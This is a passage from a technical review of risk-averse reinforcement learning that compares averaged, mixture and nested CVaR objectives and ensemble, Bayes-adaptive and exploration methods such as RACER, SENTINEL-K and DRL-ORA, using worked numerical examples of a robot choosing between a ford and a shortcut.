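The two sides are unequal, so the correct value does not satisfy the equation. The recursion uses ½ as the chance of staying at every step, but an agent that has stayed once has evidence that X is high, and its chance of staying again is ⅔. If the environment drew a new X at each step, staying would give no evidence about the next draw, and the Bellman equation would hold with a value of 4/3.

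### Which risk measures allow dynamic programming

Benyamine and colleagues prove that few risk measures over environments are compatible with dynamic programming on the original states. They consider measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the expected return and never fall when every return rises. The result is:

| Risk measure over environments | One fixed environment | New environment at every step |
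|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Best case | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation | No | Yes |
| Percentile, CVaR, exponential utility | No | No |

"Yes" means the Bellman equation holds for every finite problem in which ignorance about one state is independent of ignorance about the others and the range of possible transition probabilities has no gaps. Where the answer is "no", the equation may still hold for some problems.

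One part of the proof explains why CVaR fails. Suppose a fair coin sends the robot to one of two customers, each with its own shortcut, and each shortcut is independently unsafe with probability 0.2. Both are unsafe with probability 0.04, which gives an expected return of −5. Exactly one is unsafe with probability 0.32, which gives 2.5, and otherwise the expected return is 10. At α = 0.2, the epistemic CVaR of the whole trip is

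(0.04 × −5 + 0.16 × 2.5) / 0.2 = 1

A state-based recursion uses only the CVaR of each shortcut, which is −5, so it also returns −5. This result does not reflect that the two shortcuts are unlikely to both be unsafe. The recursion is correct in general only if the risk measure of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their risk measures, which is not true of CVaR.

Discounting rules out the exponential utility in a similar way. At β = −0.1 the shortcut is worth 4.7, so a recursion with a discount factor of ½ would value it at 2.4 one step earlier, whereas applying the utility directly to the discounted returns of 5 and −2.5 gives 3.0.

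Benyamine and colleagues combine these requirements with a known theorem about additive risk measures, which leaves only mixtures of the worst case, the best case and the expectation. A further condition on products rules out the mixtures, and the two-state example rules out the expectation when the environment is fixed.

The theorem does not show that optimising CVaR over environments is computationally infeasible. Lobo and colleagues prove that their soft-robust problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but their proof relies on the special case where the objective is the plain average. Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of the CVaR version as unknown.

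### Ways around the theorem

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) plans over pairs of a state and a posterior. At each step, it applies the risk measure to the current posterior, and the plan accounts for how future observations will change that posterior.

One test of the method used a gambler who makes six bets, each of which wins twice the stake or loses it. The gambler knows the results of ten earlier bets, and the true chance of winning is 45%, so betting is profitable. Over 100 such datasets, a Bayesian gambler that planned with a CVaR over the worst 60% of the posterior won 8.8 on average, with a variance of 9.9. A gambler that planned with the observed win rate won 6.3, with a variance of 26.5. In 40 of the datasets, that rate made betting look unprofitable, so this gambler never bet, whereas the Bayesian gambler could start betting after watching more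 results. A robust planner that prepared for the worst case and did not learn never bet. With 100 earlier results, the Bayesian gambler's advantage in average winnings disappeared, as one would expect if it came from handling ignorance.

This benefit requires more computation. The posterior is continuous, so exact planning took 66 seconds even for this small problem, compared with less than a second for the simple method. An approximation cut the time to 5 seconds with similar results.

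A second option keeps the original states but applies a risk measure over environments at every step, without planning for how the posterior will change. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a Bellman equation of this kind, and *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a quantile as the risk measure and updates the posterior during learning. As with CVaR over outcomes, applying the measure at every step compounds the pessimism. The resulting value is correct for a hundred crossings of one ford (−659) but too low for the two independent shortcuts (−5 instead of 1).

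The third option is to adjust the policy directly by gradient ascent. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, do this for the mean over environments. For a finite problem with known rewards r, discount factor γ and transition matrix T under the policy, the values of all states are

v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm samples transition matrices from the posterior, computes the gradient of the average value and draws new samples at every step, so that the policy does not adapt to one small set of environments. The same approach works for CVaR if the average covers only the worst α share of the samples. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) optimises a broader class of risk measures that includes CVaR. Gradient ascent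 may stop at a local optimum, and it finds the best policy only among those the designer allows.

That restriction matters when the environment is fixed, because an agent can then learn from what happens. Suppose the robot must make two trips and considers only the shortcut's unsafe version. A policy that always takes the shortcut has an expected total return of −10. If the robot switches to the road after a fall, the expected total is −4.5, with −5 from the first trip and an average of 0.5 from the second. A policy that depends only on the current location cannot make this switch, because both trips start from the same place.

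## Objectives that combine both kinds of risk

A robot averse only to epistemic uncertainty would cross a ford that it knows to be deadly one time in a hundred. A robot that maximizes the CVaR of a fitted critic would cross a ford on the evidence of only 50 crossings. To avoid both mistakes, an objective has to combine the spread of outcomes within each possible environment with the posterior over environments. Researchers do this in three main ways, which can give very different answers from the same posterior.

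### Averaged, mixture and nested risk

All three start from the CVaR of one crossing when the disaster rate p is known. At α = 0.05 it is

CVaR(p) = 1 − 2,020p

for rates up to 5%. For higher rates it is −100, because disasters then fill the whole of the worst 5%. After 50 clean crossings and a uniform prior, the posterior for p is the Beta(1, 51) distribution of the previous section.

Averaged risk is the mean of CVaR(p) over this posterior. Since all rates above 5% give the same CVaR, the calculation needs only the mean of p capped at 0.05:

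E[min(p, 0.05)] = ∫₀^0.05 (1 − x)⁵¹ dx = (1 − 0.95⁵²) / 52 = 0.017895

The averaged risk is therefore 1 − 2,020 × 0.017895 = −35.1.

Mixture risk is the CVaR of the return distribution pooled over all the environments. The pooled chance of disaster is the posterior mean, 1/52, so the mixture risk is 1 − 2,020/52 ≈ −37.8.

Nested risk applies CVaR twice, first to the outcomes within each environment and then to the resulting values across environments. The worst 5% of the posterior consists of environments with disaster rates above 5.7%. Each of these has a CVaR of −100, so the nested risk is −100.

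The true value is −19.2 and the fitted critic's estimate is +1, so all three objectives avoid the critic's mistake but are too pessimistic. How pessimistic they are depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior has a mean disaster rate of 50%. If the robot's designer had instead used a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, the posterior after 50 clean crossings would be Beta(1, 149):

| Objective, α = 0.05 | Uniform prior, 50 clean crossings | Beta(1, 99) prior, 50 clean crossings | Uniform prior, 5,000 clean crossings |
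|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted critic | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Averaged risk | −35.1 | −12.5 | +0.60 |
| Mixture risk | −37.8 | −12.5 | +0.60 |
| Nested risk | −100 | −52 | −0.61 |

With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the averaged and mixture risks are too optimistic, even though the prior mean equals the true rate. The 50 clean crossings lower the estimated rate to 0.67%, and the robot has no way of knowing that it was lucky. (At a true rate of 1%, 5,000 clean crossings would be all but impossible, so the last column describes a safer ford.)

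The averaged and mixture risks are close because CVaR(p) is linear up to p = 5%, so the order of averaging doesn't matter there. They differ only because the posterior gives some probability to rates above 5%. Linearity also means neither risk penalises uncertainty among rates below 5%. Under both, a ford with a known rate of 1% and a ford whose rate is equally likely to be 0 or 2% score −19.2, whereas the nested risk of the uncertain ford is −39.4.

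The choice of objective can change the robot's decision. At α = 0.2, the well-known road has a CVaR of −3. The shortcut has a CVaR of 10 if it is sound (probability 0.8) and −20 if it is unsafe (probability 0.2). Its averaged risk is 4, so the robot takes the shortcut under that objective. Pooling the two cases gives a 10% chance of −20 and a mixture risk of −5, and the nested risk is −20, so the robot takes the road under either of these objectives.

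Nested risk is not always the most cautious of the three. Suppose a route is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind always returns −4, and the other returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the CVaR is −4 for both, so the nested risk is −4. The worst half of the pooled outcomes consists of −10 with probability 0.1 and −4 with probability 0.4, so the mixture risk is (0.1 × −10 + 0.4 × −4) / 0.5 = −5.2.

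### Nested risk over an ensemble

Eriksson and colleagues call nested risk "composite" and averaged risk "additive". Their composite risk accepts any two risk measures, an inner one for outcomes and an outer one for environments. They prove that it is coherent whenever both measures are, which for returns means four things:

- If one return is never lower than another, its value is never lower either.
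- Doubling every return doubles the value.
- A guaranteed extra 10 adds 10 to the value.
- The value of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate values, so diversifying never counts as a disadvantage.

Variance fails the second condition, because doubling the returns quadruples it. CVaR meets all four. Averaged and mixture CVaR are also coherent, so the theorem is a reason to prefer CVaR to variance but not to prefer nesting.

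Averaged risk is nested risk with the mean as the outer measure. Eriksson and colleagues prove that composite risk is at least as large as additive risk. Their theorem treats risk as a loss, but their experiments use the lower tail of returns, for which the inequality reverses. With the same inner level, nested CVaR is never higher than averaged CVaR.

They compared the averaged and nested estimates on a mixture of 100 normal distributions with random weights, means and variances, using the CVaR of returns drawn from the mixture as the reference. Over 100 runs, the averaged estimate was too optimistic, especially at small α, and the nested estimate was closer. But the reference is the mixture risk, which can be calculated directly by pooling, so the test shows only that nesting approximated it better than averaging did.

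This ranking doesn't hold in general. Suppose returns within each environment are normal with standard deviation s, and the mean returns of the environments are normal with standard deviation t. At any level α, the three risks lie below the overall mean by amounts proportional to

- s for averaged risk
- √(s² + t²) for mixture risk
- s + t for nested risk

Nested risk is closer than averaged risk to the mixture risk only if the epistemic uncertainty t is more than 4/3 of the aleatoric uncertainty s.

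SENTINEL-K, the algorithm of Eriksson and colleagues, trains K categorical critics, and each critic receives any given transition with probability 1/3. The main experiments use four critics and set both CVaR levels to 0.25. Since a quarter of four critics is one, the outer CVaR is the lowest of the four estimates. Before this step, the algorithm multiplies each estimate by a weight intended to reduce the influence of outliers, but the formula has the opposite effect. In the paper's worked example, the critic furthest from the pooled distribution gets a weight of 0.40 and the closest gets 0.26. This makes it hard to tell what the weights contribute.

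The main test is a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles, where a crash ends the episode. The table shows means and standard errors over 20 training runs:

| Agent | Crashes during training | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN (Clements and colleagues) | 1,061 ± 14 | 24.5 |
| One categorical critic, risk-neutral | 840 ± 150 | 26.0 |
| Four critics, averaged CVaR | 646 ± 128 | 26.8 |
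| Four critics, risk-neutral | 617 ± 100 | 26.6 |
| Four critics, nested CVaR | 341 ± 44 | 27.4 |

The nested agent crashed about half as often as the other ensembles and had the highest return, partly because the reward penalises unsafe driving. Averaged CVaR did no better than the risk-neutral ensemble, so caution about randomness alone made no visible difference, and the improvement came from adding the outer step. The table doesn't show whether the inner CVaR helps once the outer step is in place, because it has no agent that takes the lowest of the four critics' means. It has no mixture-risk agent either. The ensemble took more than three times as long to train as a single categorical critic.

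### Pooling the critics' distributions

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) uses mixture risk to teach a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off road. The car learns by driving, so it risks rolling over while its critics have been trained on little data. Each critic in the ensemble learns from its own estimate at the next state, so disagreement about later states propagates to earlier ones. To evaluate an action, RACER averages the probabilities that the critics assign to each return and takes the CVaR of the resulting mixture distribution. The policy is trained to maximise this CVaR, at a default level of α = 0.1.

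They prove that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is never above the average of the critics' own CVaRs. The printed proof confuses pooling two distributions with adding two returns, but the result is correct and follows from another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max over c of { c − E[max(0, c − R)] / α }

The pooled CVaR uses a single threshold c for all the critics. Each critic's value is at least as high with its own best threshold, so the average of the separate CVaRs is at least the pooled CVaR.

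Stachowicz and Levine call the difference the ensemble CVaR gap and treat it as the penalty for epistemic uncertainty. At the ford it is −35.1 − (−37.8) = 2.7. Eriksson and colleagues define the same difference but call it aleatory risk. That name is misleading because the difference is zero whenever the environment is known, no matter how random the outcomes are.

The gap can also be zero when the critics disagree, as with the ford whose rate is either 0 or 2%. Stachowicz and Levine give another example, in which two critics have different tails but the gap is zero. In random mixtures of normal distributions, though, the gap closely tracked the difference between the critics' tails.

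The advantage of pooling is clearer when only one critic predicts a real danger. Suppose that in an ensemble of ten, one critic gives a 10% chance of −100 at the ford and the other nine predict +1 with certainty. At α = 0.05, the averaged risk is −9.1 and the mixture risk is −19.2. Stachowicz and Levine show a similar case in a simulated rollover. Shortly before the rollover, only one critic gave noticeable probability to a very low return. The mean of the pooled distribution stayed high, but its CVaR fell sharply.

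The method works in this case, but it is fragile because all three risks reflect the danger only through that one critic. After 50 clean crossings, bootstrapped critics with no built-in prior all estimate +1 for the ford, so the cautious values calculated from the Beta posterior come from the prior, not the data.

The first of RACER's two further safeguards is a term in the critics' training loss that narrows their return distributions for actions within the current speed limit and widens them for actions beyond it. If a critic's distribution for an action were spread evenly from −100 to +1, its CVaR at α = 0.05 would be about −97.5, so the policy would avoid that action. The policy is cautious in this way because the designer chose to treat faster driving as unfamiliar.

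The second safeguard is an adaptive speed limit. It starts low, and training raises it as long as driving faster is predicted to improve the CVaR. The designer must know in advance which actions are cautious, which is easy for a car because slow driving is usually safe.

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER in two simulated driving environments and on a simulated running robot that must stay upright. They counted failures over 250,000 training steps, averaged over five runs:

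| Agent | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, a standard risk-neutral method | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| RACER without the epistemic terms | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 152 | 26 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |

On flat ground, failures fell from 287 to 122 without the epistemic terms and to 69 with them, so the terms had a large effect but most of the reduction didn't depend on them. The comparison removes all explicit handling of epistemic uncertainty at once, so it doesn't separate the effects of the ensemble and the widening term. RACER's final speed on flat ground was 6.8 metres per second, against 5.9 for soft actor-critic. WCSAC, which takes the CVaR of a single normal distribution, failed 253 times on flat ground and trained unstably.

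The real car failed twice during training with RACER and four times with soft actor-critic. Two of the soft actor-critic failures happened above 2 metres per second, and neither of RACER's did. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion. RACER also learned to complete a lap in 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for soft actor-critic.

### CVaR when the agent plans to learn

Mixture risk can also cover a whole sequence of decisions, during which the agent learns about its environment. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) maximises the CVaR of the total return over an episode, given a belief about which environment the agent is in. The agent's state includes the history so far, so the policy can depend on past events, such as a fall on the shortcut.

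They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can change both the belief over environments and the transition probabilities within each one. The factors by which the adversary multiplies these probabilities may have a product of at most 1/α along any sequence of events. At the ford with α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the adversary can make every disaster 20 times as likely. For example, it makes the environment with a disaster rate of 5.7% about 1.73 times as likely and a disaster within that environment about 11.55 times as likely, for a product of 20. The expected return falls to 1 − 101 × 20/52 = −37.8, which is the mixture risk.

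Over several steps, the agent tracks how much of this budget the adversary has left. If the adversary makes a disaster 20 times as likely and it happens, the budget is used up and the true probabilities apply from then on. Making disasters more likely also makes safe crossings less likely, so after a safe crossing the level falls from 0.05 to about 0.031, and the adversary can change later probabilities by more.

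The algorithm finds a policy using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The adversary can choose from infinitely many changes, so the algorithm uses a statistical model of earlier simulations to pick which change to try next.

One test is a betting game in which an agent starts with 10 units of money and can make six bets. Its belief about the chance of winning each bet is a Beta(10/11, 1/11) distribution, which has a mean of 91% but allows a small chance that the agent nearly always loses. A planner that uses only the mean would estimate the probability of losing all six bets at about one in 1.8 million. Under the full belief, that probability is 1.9%, because the same unknown chance of winning applies to every bet. At α = 0.03, the mean-based planner averaged 0 in its worst 3% of games, while the new algorithm averaged 9.98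 by hardly betting.

In a driving task with uncertain traffic, the new algorithm's mean return in the worst fifth of trips was 27.8, compared with 20.4 for the planner that used average probabilities. A planner that maximised expected return averaged 21.5 in the worst fifth, but its mean over all trips was 50.2, compared with 38.3 for the new algorithm.

In these tests, Rigter and colleagues drew every environment from the same prior that the planners used, so the results show that the algorithm plans well when its prior is correct, not that it protects against a wrong one. The algorithm also has to compute a posterior at every step of every simulated future, which limits it to simple priors and small problems. 1R2R, a later method by the same three researchers, applies a single risk measure to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when learning from fixed data.

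### Weighted sums and safety filters

Another approach estimates the two uncertainties separately and combines them in a weighted sum. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023) argue in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* that such a sum underestimates the effect of epistemic uncertainty and leads to excessive risk-taking, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training and aleatoric uncertainty does not.

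Whether this is true depends on what is summed. The variance of the shortcut's return averages 45 within environments, and the variance between the environments' means is 36. With equal weights the sum is 81, which equals the variance of the pooled distribution, so the sum omits none of the variance. The objection is stronger for averaged CVaR, which ignores how much the environments' tail risks differ.

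Their alternative keeps a belief over the parameters of the return distribution, conditions the distribution on a summary of that belief, and takes the action with the highest mean minus variance. This score depends on the units of reward. The road has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25.6, so it scores −19.6. The shortcut has a mean of 7 and a variance of 81, so it scores −74. If the designer divided every reward by 100, the road would score 0.057 and the shortcut 0.062, and the robot would switch to the shortcut.

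On two Atari games and a highway simulator, the method earned more reward over ten runs than agents that used one kind of uncertainty or a weighted sum of both. Malekzadeh and colleagues measured only total reward, so the tests provide little evidence about the worst cases.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving controller with five quantile critics, using bootstrap resampling and fixed random networks. Its policy maximises the average of the critics' CVaRs at α = 0.25. This averaged-risk objective does not penalise disagreement between the critics. The controller measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the five CVaRs and randomness by the spread of returns within each critic's worst quarter. It combines these measures into a single number, which it uses to control a safety filter rather than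 to train the policy.

The standard deviation of the CVaRs depends only on the lower tail, unlike a variance averaged over all the quantiles. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation is 10.1 for the earlier pair of critics that differed in their two lowest quantiles and 0 for the pair that differed in their two highest.

The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the car a safe distance from other vehicles and the road edge. It relaxes the constraint when the combined uncertainty is low and tightens it when the uncertainty is unusually high. In dense traffic, the controller had to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights:

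| Version | Reached its goal | Violations, such as collisions | Stopped making progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Filter adjusted by uncertainty | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The adjustment clearly improved on the fixed filter, which mostly kept the car standing still. But the results come from three training runs, and no version adjusted the filter by disagreement alone, so they can't show whether separating the two uncertainties helped. The filter could tighten at a busy but familiar intersection just as it would at an unfamiliar one. The five critics also share an averaged training target, which removes much of their disagreement about later states.

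### One risk level or two

Mixture risk has one level, α, and nested risk has two. For the ford after 50 clean crossings with a uniform prior, the two levels give:

| Level over environments | Mean of outcomes (inner level 1) | Worst 5% of outcomes (inner level 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −35.1 |
| 0.5 | −2.3 | −59.2 |
| 0.05 | −6.6 | −100 |

Nested risk with both levels at 0.05 is much more cautious than mixture risk at 0.05. The adversary can multiply the probability of an environment by up to 20 and the probability of an outcome within it by up to another 20, or 400 in all, compared with 20 for mixture risk. If both levels are about 0.22, so that they multiply to 0.05, the nested risk is −20.5. Mixture risk at 0.05 is never higher than nested risk with levels that multiply to 0.05, because under mixture risk the adversary can divide the total factor of 20 differently in each environment.

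The argument for a single risk level is that only the overall probabilities matter to an agent making one decision. If the posterior is correct, the mixture risk at 5% is the average of the worst 5% of possible outcomes.

This argument fails if the agent faces the same unknown environment many times but applies the argument to each run separately. On the next run, the robot's shortcut is as dangerous as the familiar path that causes a fall one time in ten. If the return on either path is −20 after a fall and 10 otherwise, both have a mixture risk of −20 at α = 0.05.

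If the robot commits to one route for a hundred runs, however, the worst 5% of totals average about 500 on the familiar path and about −690 on the shortcut. Mixture risk therefore distinguishes the two routes if it is computed on the total return over the whole period in which the unknown fact stays the same. The Bayes-adaptive approach can do this, but a critic whose episodes last one run cannot.

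Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue for separate parameters for the two kinds of risk. One sets the share of worst outcomes to consider, as in CVaR, and the other sets how well a probability distribution must explain the data to count as plausible. The agent prepares for the worst of the plausible distributions. This method requires a plausibility cut-off but no prior.

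After 50 clean crossings of the ford, the likelihood of a disaster rate p is (1 − p)⁵⁰ times that of a rate of zero. If a rate counts as plausible when this ratio is at least 0.5, p can be up to 1.4%, and the worst CVaR at 5% among the plausible rates is −26.8. A cut-off of 0.05 allows rates up to 5.8% and lowers the worst CVaR to −100, while a cut-off of 0.95 raises it to −1.1. The worst CVaR is as sensitive to the cut-off as mixture risk is to the prior.

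They also object to averaging tail risks in a related setting, where a developer calculates a medical model's CVaR for each patient and then averages the results. Small errors on most patients can then offset severe errors on a few. The shortcut's averaged risk of 4 has the same flaw, because the low risk of its sound version offsets the high risk of its unsafe one.

Löhr and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated car that plans from recorded data. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and is better on average than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. An agent that maximised CVaR using the observed crash frequencies took the short route until the data contained a crash. The agent that used the set of plausible distributions always took the detour and never crashed.

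The comparison isolates the effect of ignorance well, because both agents were equally averse to bad outcomes. However, the detour was the right choice no matter how much data the agents had, so an agent that avoided all hazards regardless of the evidence would have done just as well. A harder test would include a route that looks hazardous at first but turns out to be safe.

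## Avoiding the unknown while learning, and with fixed data

A route that looks hazardous to a robot may only be unfamiliar, and the robot can find out whether it is safe by taking it. An agent averse to epistemic uncertainty avoids the route, so it never collects the data that could show this. With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot collect more data, and the same aversion mainly protects it from actions the data do not cover.

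The robot's shortcut, which is unsafe with probability 0.2, shows how much return the robot can lose by being cautious while it is still learning. Over a hundred trips, the road returns 600 on average. If the robot instead takes the shortcut until it falls once and then goes back to the road, it averages about 916. It gets 1,000 if the shortcut is safe and about 578 if it is unsafe, since it then makes one good trip on average before falling. This strategy also does better in the worst fifth of cases, those in which the shortcut is unsafe, averaging about 578 compared with about 530 for the worst fifth of hundred-trip totals on the road.

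If a fall destroyed the robot, the worst fifth would average −10 instead of 578. Experimenting is therefore attractive when the agent can survive accidents and has many trips left to use what it learns. Clements and colleagues' agent accordingly seeks out epistemic uncertainty, while RACER's adaptive speed limit lets the car enter unfamiliar territory gradually.

### Optimism about the return distribution

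An agent that wants a good worst case can still explore by being optimistic about worst cases it knows little about. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, do this by editing the learned return distribution. Let F(x) be the estimated probability that the return is x or lower, and let n be the number of times the agent has tried the action. For every x below the highest possible return, they replace F(x) with

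max(0, F(x) − c/√n)

where c sets the degree of optimism. This takes probability c/√n away from the lowest returns and moves it to the highest possible return. An action the agent has hardly tried looks almost perfect, and the bonus shrinks as n grows. The agent uses the edited distributions both to choose actions by CVaR and to build its training targets. In large problems, where it cannot count visits, it estimates n from how much a model of the visited states changes when it trains on one more visit.

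The size of the shift comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. Keramati and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the edited CVaR is at least the true CVaR with high probability, for every state, action and level α at once. The proof covers evaluating a given policy in a finite problem, not finding the best one. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* bounds regret, the total loss from acting suboptimally while learning. Its general bound is proportional to 1/α, so it is twenty times as large at α = 0.05 as at α = 1.

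The edited tail is too high by design, and for rare disasters it can stay too high for a long time. Suppose the robot can cross the river by the ford, with its 1% chance of −100, or by a bridge that always returns 0. The bridge has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. For 95% confidence, the inequality gives c of about 1.22. If the observed disaster rate is 1%, the edited distribution contains no disasters until about 15,000 crossings, and the robot switches to the bridge only after about 16,600 crossings and 166 disasters. With a confidence interval designed for rare events, it would usually switch after one or two disasters. The inequality allows the same error everywhere in the distribution, and that error is far too large for the tail.

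In practice, Keramati and colleagues tune c by trying a few values. With c = 0.1, the robot would switch after about 110 crossings.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks at α = 0.25. One was a machine-replacement problem with a chain of 25 states, in which the agent has to reach the end of the chain to discover the best policy. The method quickly reached the CVaR of the best policy, which they could calculate exactly. It also learned faster than agents that explored by random actions in a simulation of HIV treatment. In the third, a simulation of type 1 diabetes, they tuned the method on one virtual patient and tested it on three others. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar was:

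| Patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism roughly halved the number of severe episodes compared with taking random actions, because the agent found a good policy sooner. This comparison doesn't show how optimism would fare against avoiding unfamiliar doses. Keramati and colleagues limit their method to settings where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic", which excludes the robot crossing a ford that could destroy it.

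### Changing the risk level during learning

Another option is to change how cautious the agent is as it learns. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *DRL-ORA* that this might help. On a pole-balancing task, a distributional critic whose CVaR level rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and then fell back to 0.1 outperformed critics with fixed levels. Their algorithm adjusts the level automatically.

The algorithm trains an ensemble of distributional critics and records the mean return each one predicts for an action. It uses the spread of these means as its measure of epistemic uncertainty, and applies CVaR to the means at a level α that can differ between states and actions. After each step, it measures how much the latest update changed the CVaR at every candidate level, and favours the level with the smallest total change so far.

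Suppose five critics estimate the shortcut's mean return at −5, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and an update raises the −5 to −2. The CVaR rises by 3 at α = 0.2 but by only 0.6 at α = 1, and the smaller change favours α = 1. If the update instead lowered each 10 to 4, the CVaR would stay at −5 for α = 0.2 but fall by 4.8 for α = 1, which would favour α = 0.2.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a small random perturbation in the selection rule, the accumulated change exceeds that of the best fixed level by an amount that grows only as the square root of the number of steps. This guarantees stability, but not safety or accuracy. The estimates for an action the agent never takes don't change, so every level ties. The random perturbation in the published algorithm then tips the choice towards the highest level, α = 1, which is neutral towards ignorance. The levels would also tie if all the critics put the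 ford at +1 after 50 clean crossings.

In their experiments the agent was neutral towards random outcomes, so the results concern epistemic risk alone. One task was to fly a small simulated drone to a target among obstacles. The table shows the percentages of 500 test flights that succeeded and that ended in a collision. TOP is an earlier method that switches between preset degrees of optimism and pessimism.

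| Number of obstacles | DRL-ORA: success / collision | TOP: success / collision | Fixed α = 1: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 / 6 | 90 / 1 | 88 / 4 |
| 6 | 81 / 13 | 78 / 5 | 74 / 10 |
| 12 | 64 / 28 | 60 / 26 | 52 / 25 |

DRL-ORA reached the target most often but also collided most often, so adapting the risk level improved the score without making flights safer. Wu and colleagues observed that in this task and in a packing problem, the algorithm grew more cautious later, when the critics' estimates differed more.

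### Caution first, exploration later

Song, Wang and Zhou recommend the opposite order. In *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, the agent keeps a posterior over transition probabilities. It values each action by the reward plus the discounted posterior α quantile of the expected next value. A low α penalises epistemic uncertainty and a high α rewards it.

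After 50 clean crossings and with a uniform prior on the disaster rate, the ford's expected return is −3.5 at the 0.1 quantile, −0.4 at the median and +0.8 at the 0.9 quantile. The robot would therefore take the bridge at the first two levels and the ford at the third. After 5,000 clean crossings, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 0.95 and 1.00, so the choice of level hardly matters. Song and colleagues prove more generally that the average gap between the agent's value and the true value is negative for α below 0.5 and positive above it, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions.

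The algorithm recomputes its policy at the start of each episode, an artificial stretch of random length. In episode k, the quantile level for a state and action is

α = max{1 − δ r ln(2k)/√k, α_min}

where r is the number of visits to that state and action divided by the average over all of them (counting an untried action as visited once), δ sets the strength of the caution, and α_min is a floor. With δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, the levels are:

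| Visits relative to the average | Episode 10 | Episode 100 | Episode 1,000 | Episode 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The caution therefore applies mainly to actions with at least an average number of visits. Once the agent mostly follows a few familiar routes, an untried action has a small r, and the formula makes the agent optimistic about it even early on. The agent is cautious about all actions only while its visits are few and spread about evenly among them.

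Song and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly as √T over T steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This holds whether the benchmark is the best policy in the true environment or the best robust policy under the current posterior. Part of the bound is proportional to δ and reflects the regret added by extra caution early on.

They also prove a guarantee for low quantiles. To ensure with 90% posterior probability that a policy does at least as well as predicted from every one of 16 states, the quantile level used at each step must be about 0.0066, not 0.1. The resulting estimate is a valid lower bound, but it can be far below the actual 0.1 quantile of the policy's value.

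Their experiments show that an agent that avoids what it doesn't know can fail to learn about it. In RiverSwim, a standard test, the agent starts at the left end of a chain with a tiny reward nearby and has to move right repeatedly to find a much larger one. On a chain of six states, an agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned almost nothing but the tiny reward. On a chain of ten, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret kept growing at a constant rate. The adaptive agent reached the right end and had lower regret than posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling that draws a whole environment from the posterior and acts optimally for it.

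The second test was a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with a shortcut that led into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. The adaptive agent and all three fixed-quantile agents had lower regret than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew an environment where the shortcut looked safe. A fixed quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. The adaptive agent's policies also generally had the highest 0.1 quantile of value under the posterior. As in the diabetes experiment, no mistake was fatal, because an agent in a hole could climb out with probability 0.2 at each attempt, which took about five steps on average.

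Like other objectives averse only to epistemic uncertainty, this one applies to expected values. Song and colleagues deliberately leave out aleatoric risk, which comes from the environment.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from recorded data and cannot try anything new. Rigter explains that a policy optimised in a model learned from such data tends to exploit the parts of the model that the data don't cover, where the model is wrong. This happens even if the errors are purely random. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be 7.7 on average, and an agent that maximises estimated value will choose that action.

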